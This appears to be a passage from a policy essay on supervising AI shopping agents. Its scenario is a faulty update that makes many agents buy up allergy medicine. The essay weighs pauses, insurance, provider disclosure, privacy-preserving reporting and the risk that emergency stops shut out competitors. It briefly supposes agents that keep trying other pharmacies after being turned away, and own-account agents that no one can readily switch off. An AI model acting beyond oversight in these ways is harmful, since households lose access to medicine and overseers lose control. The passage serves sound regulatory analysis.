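Under differentiated terms, a pharmacy can require agents to identify themselves, then pause all agents from one provider. If every pharmacy did this after ten minutes, the agents would have bought about 6,700 packs, or less than six days' normal supply. But each pharmacy would have to notice the rush on its own, and agents that one pharmacy turned away might try another. Pharmacies that reacted late could sell out. Certified delegation could reduce this risk by requiring providers to test updates and limit their agents' combined orders, as the EU requires of trading firms.

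Sellers could also demand insurance before admitting a provider's agents. This would make it easier for pharmacies to recover their costs, and perhaps for households to recover their money. But a family that could not buy the medicine would still find it hard to prove that the provider's agents had taken the pack it would have bought. A regulator's fine might be the only practical way to make the provider pay for that harm.

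With principal disclosure, the most useful new fact is the provider's name. Several pharmacies that compared their orders would soon see that the same provider was behind them, but they could identify the update only if the disclosure included the software version. Each of the 200 pharmacies would still hold its own separate record. Somebody would have to collect these records within minutes to stop the orders, since a report the next morning would only help with refunds.

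Own-account agents are harder to supervise. Maya would notice an unexpected confirmation and might cancel before the pharmacy shipped the medicine, but an own-account agent has no household to do this. If the law protected the agent from its former provider, the provider might have no right to switch it off, and getting a court order could take much longer than an hour. A payment company could freeze the agent's wallets if its contract allowed that. Requiring a human owner or insurance would make oversight easier.

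### The costs of supervision

A complete record of who bought the medicine would show which families probably have a child with allergies. A regulator does not need names to see the buying pattern. Pharmacies could report only the product, time, quantity, and the agent's provider and software version, and keep customers' names for refunds or a safety recall. Even these reports could identify someone who buys a rare medicine in a small town, so pharmacies should combine small numbers before reporting them.

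American share markets have moved in this direction. Brokers no longer have to report certain customer details to the Consolidated Audit Trail, but regulators can still request them through an older system, according to an SEC notice. This lets regulators monitor trading without keeping every investor's details in the central database. A similar arrangement for medicine would protect privacy better than one large register of households' purchases, though investigations would take longer.

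The power to stop agents quickly can also be used to exclude competitors. A marketplace with its own shopping agent could describe heavy traffic from a rival's agent as a malfunction. Zhang and Xu write that the same technical restriction can serve both "safety-preserving and exclusionary functions". The danger extends beyond marketplaces, because Cloudflare and Akamai already carry out many of the refusals that agents encounter. If they also controlled emergency stops, a mistake by either could shut agents out of thousands of shops.

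Financial law offers a partial answer. Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, exchanges must tell regulators what triggers a trading halt. Their fees must be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory, although exchanges may charge more to firms that cancel a large share of their orders. A shopping law could let a marketplace pause one provider's agents for an hour, then require the marketplace to show its evidence to the provider and a regulator. An hour would be enough to contain the medicine orders, but a disabled customer who depended on a blocked agent might need an exception.

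Giving the job to providers would make them gatekeepers too. A provider that checks every order can build a detailed record of what its users buy. If it runs its agents on users' devices, it may never see the orders, but the devices could send it anonymous counts of each product. The provider could then detect the rush for allergy medicine without learning that Maya had ordered a pack.

None of this works as well if no company runs the agents. The 40,000 households might be using the same free program on their own computers, with a faulty update from a volunteer. There would be no provider to halt the orders or pay for the harm, and the volunteer would probably have little money. Each household might also sign its requests with a different key, so the pharmacies couldn't tell that the orders were connected. A payment company might be the first to notice, but it would see only thousands of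 ordinary $12 payments to pharmacies.
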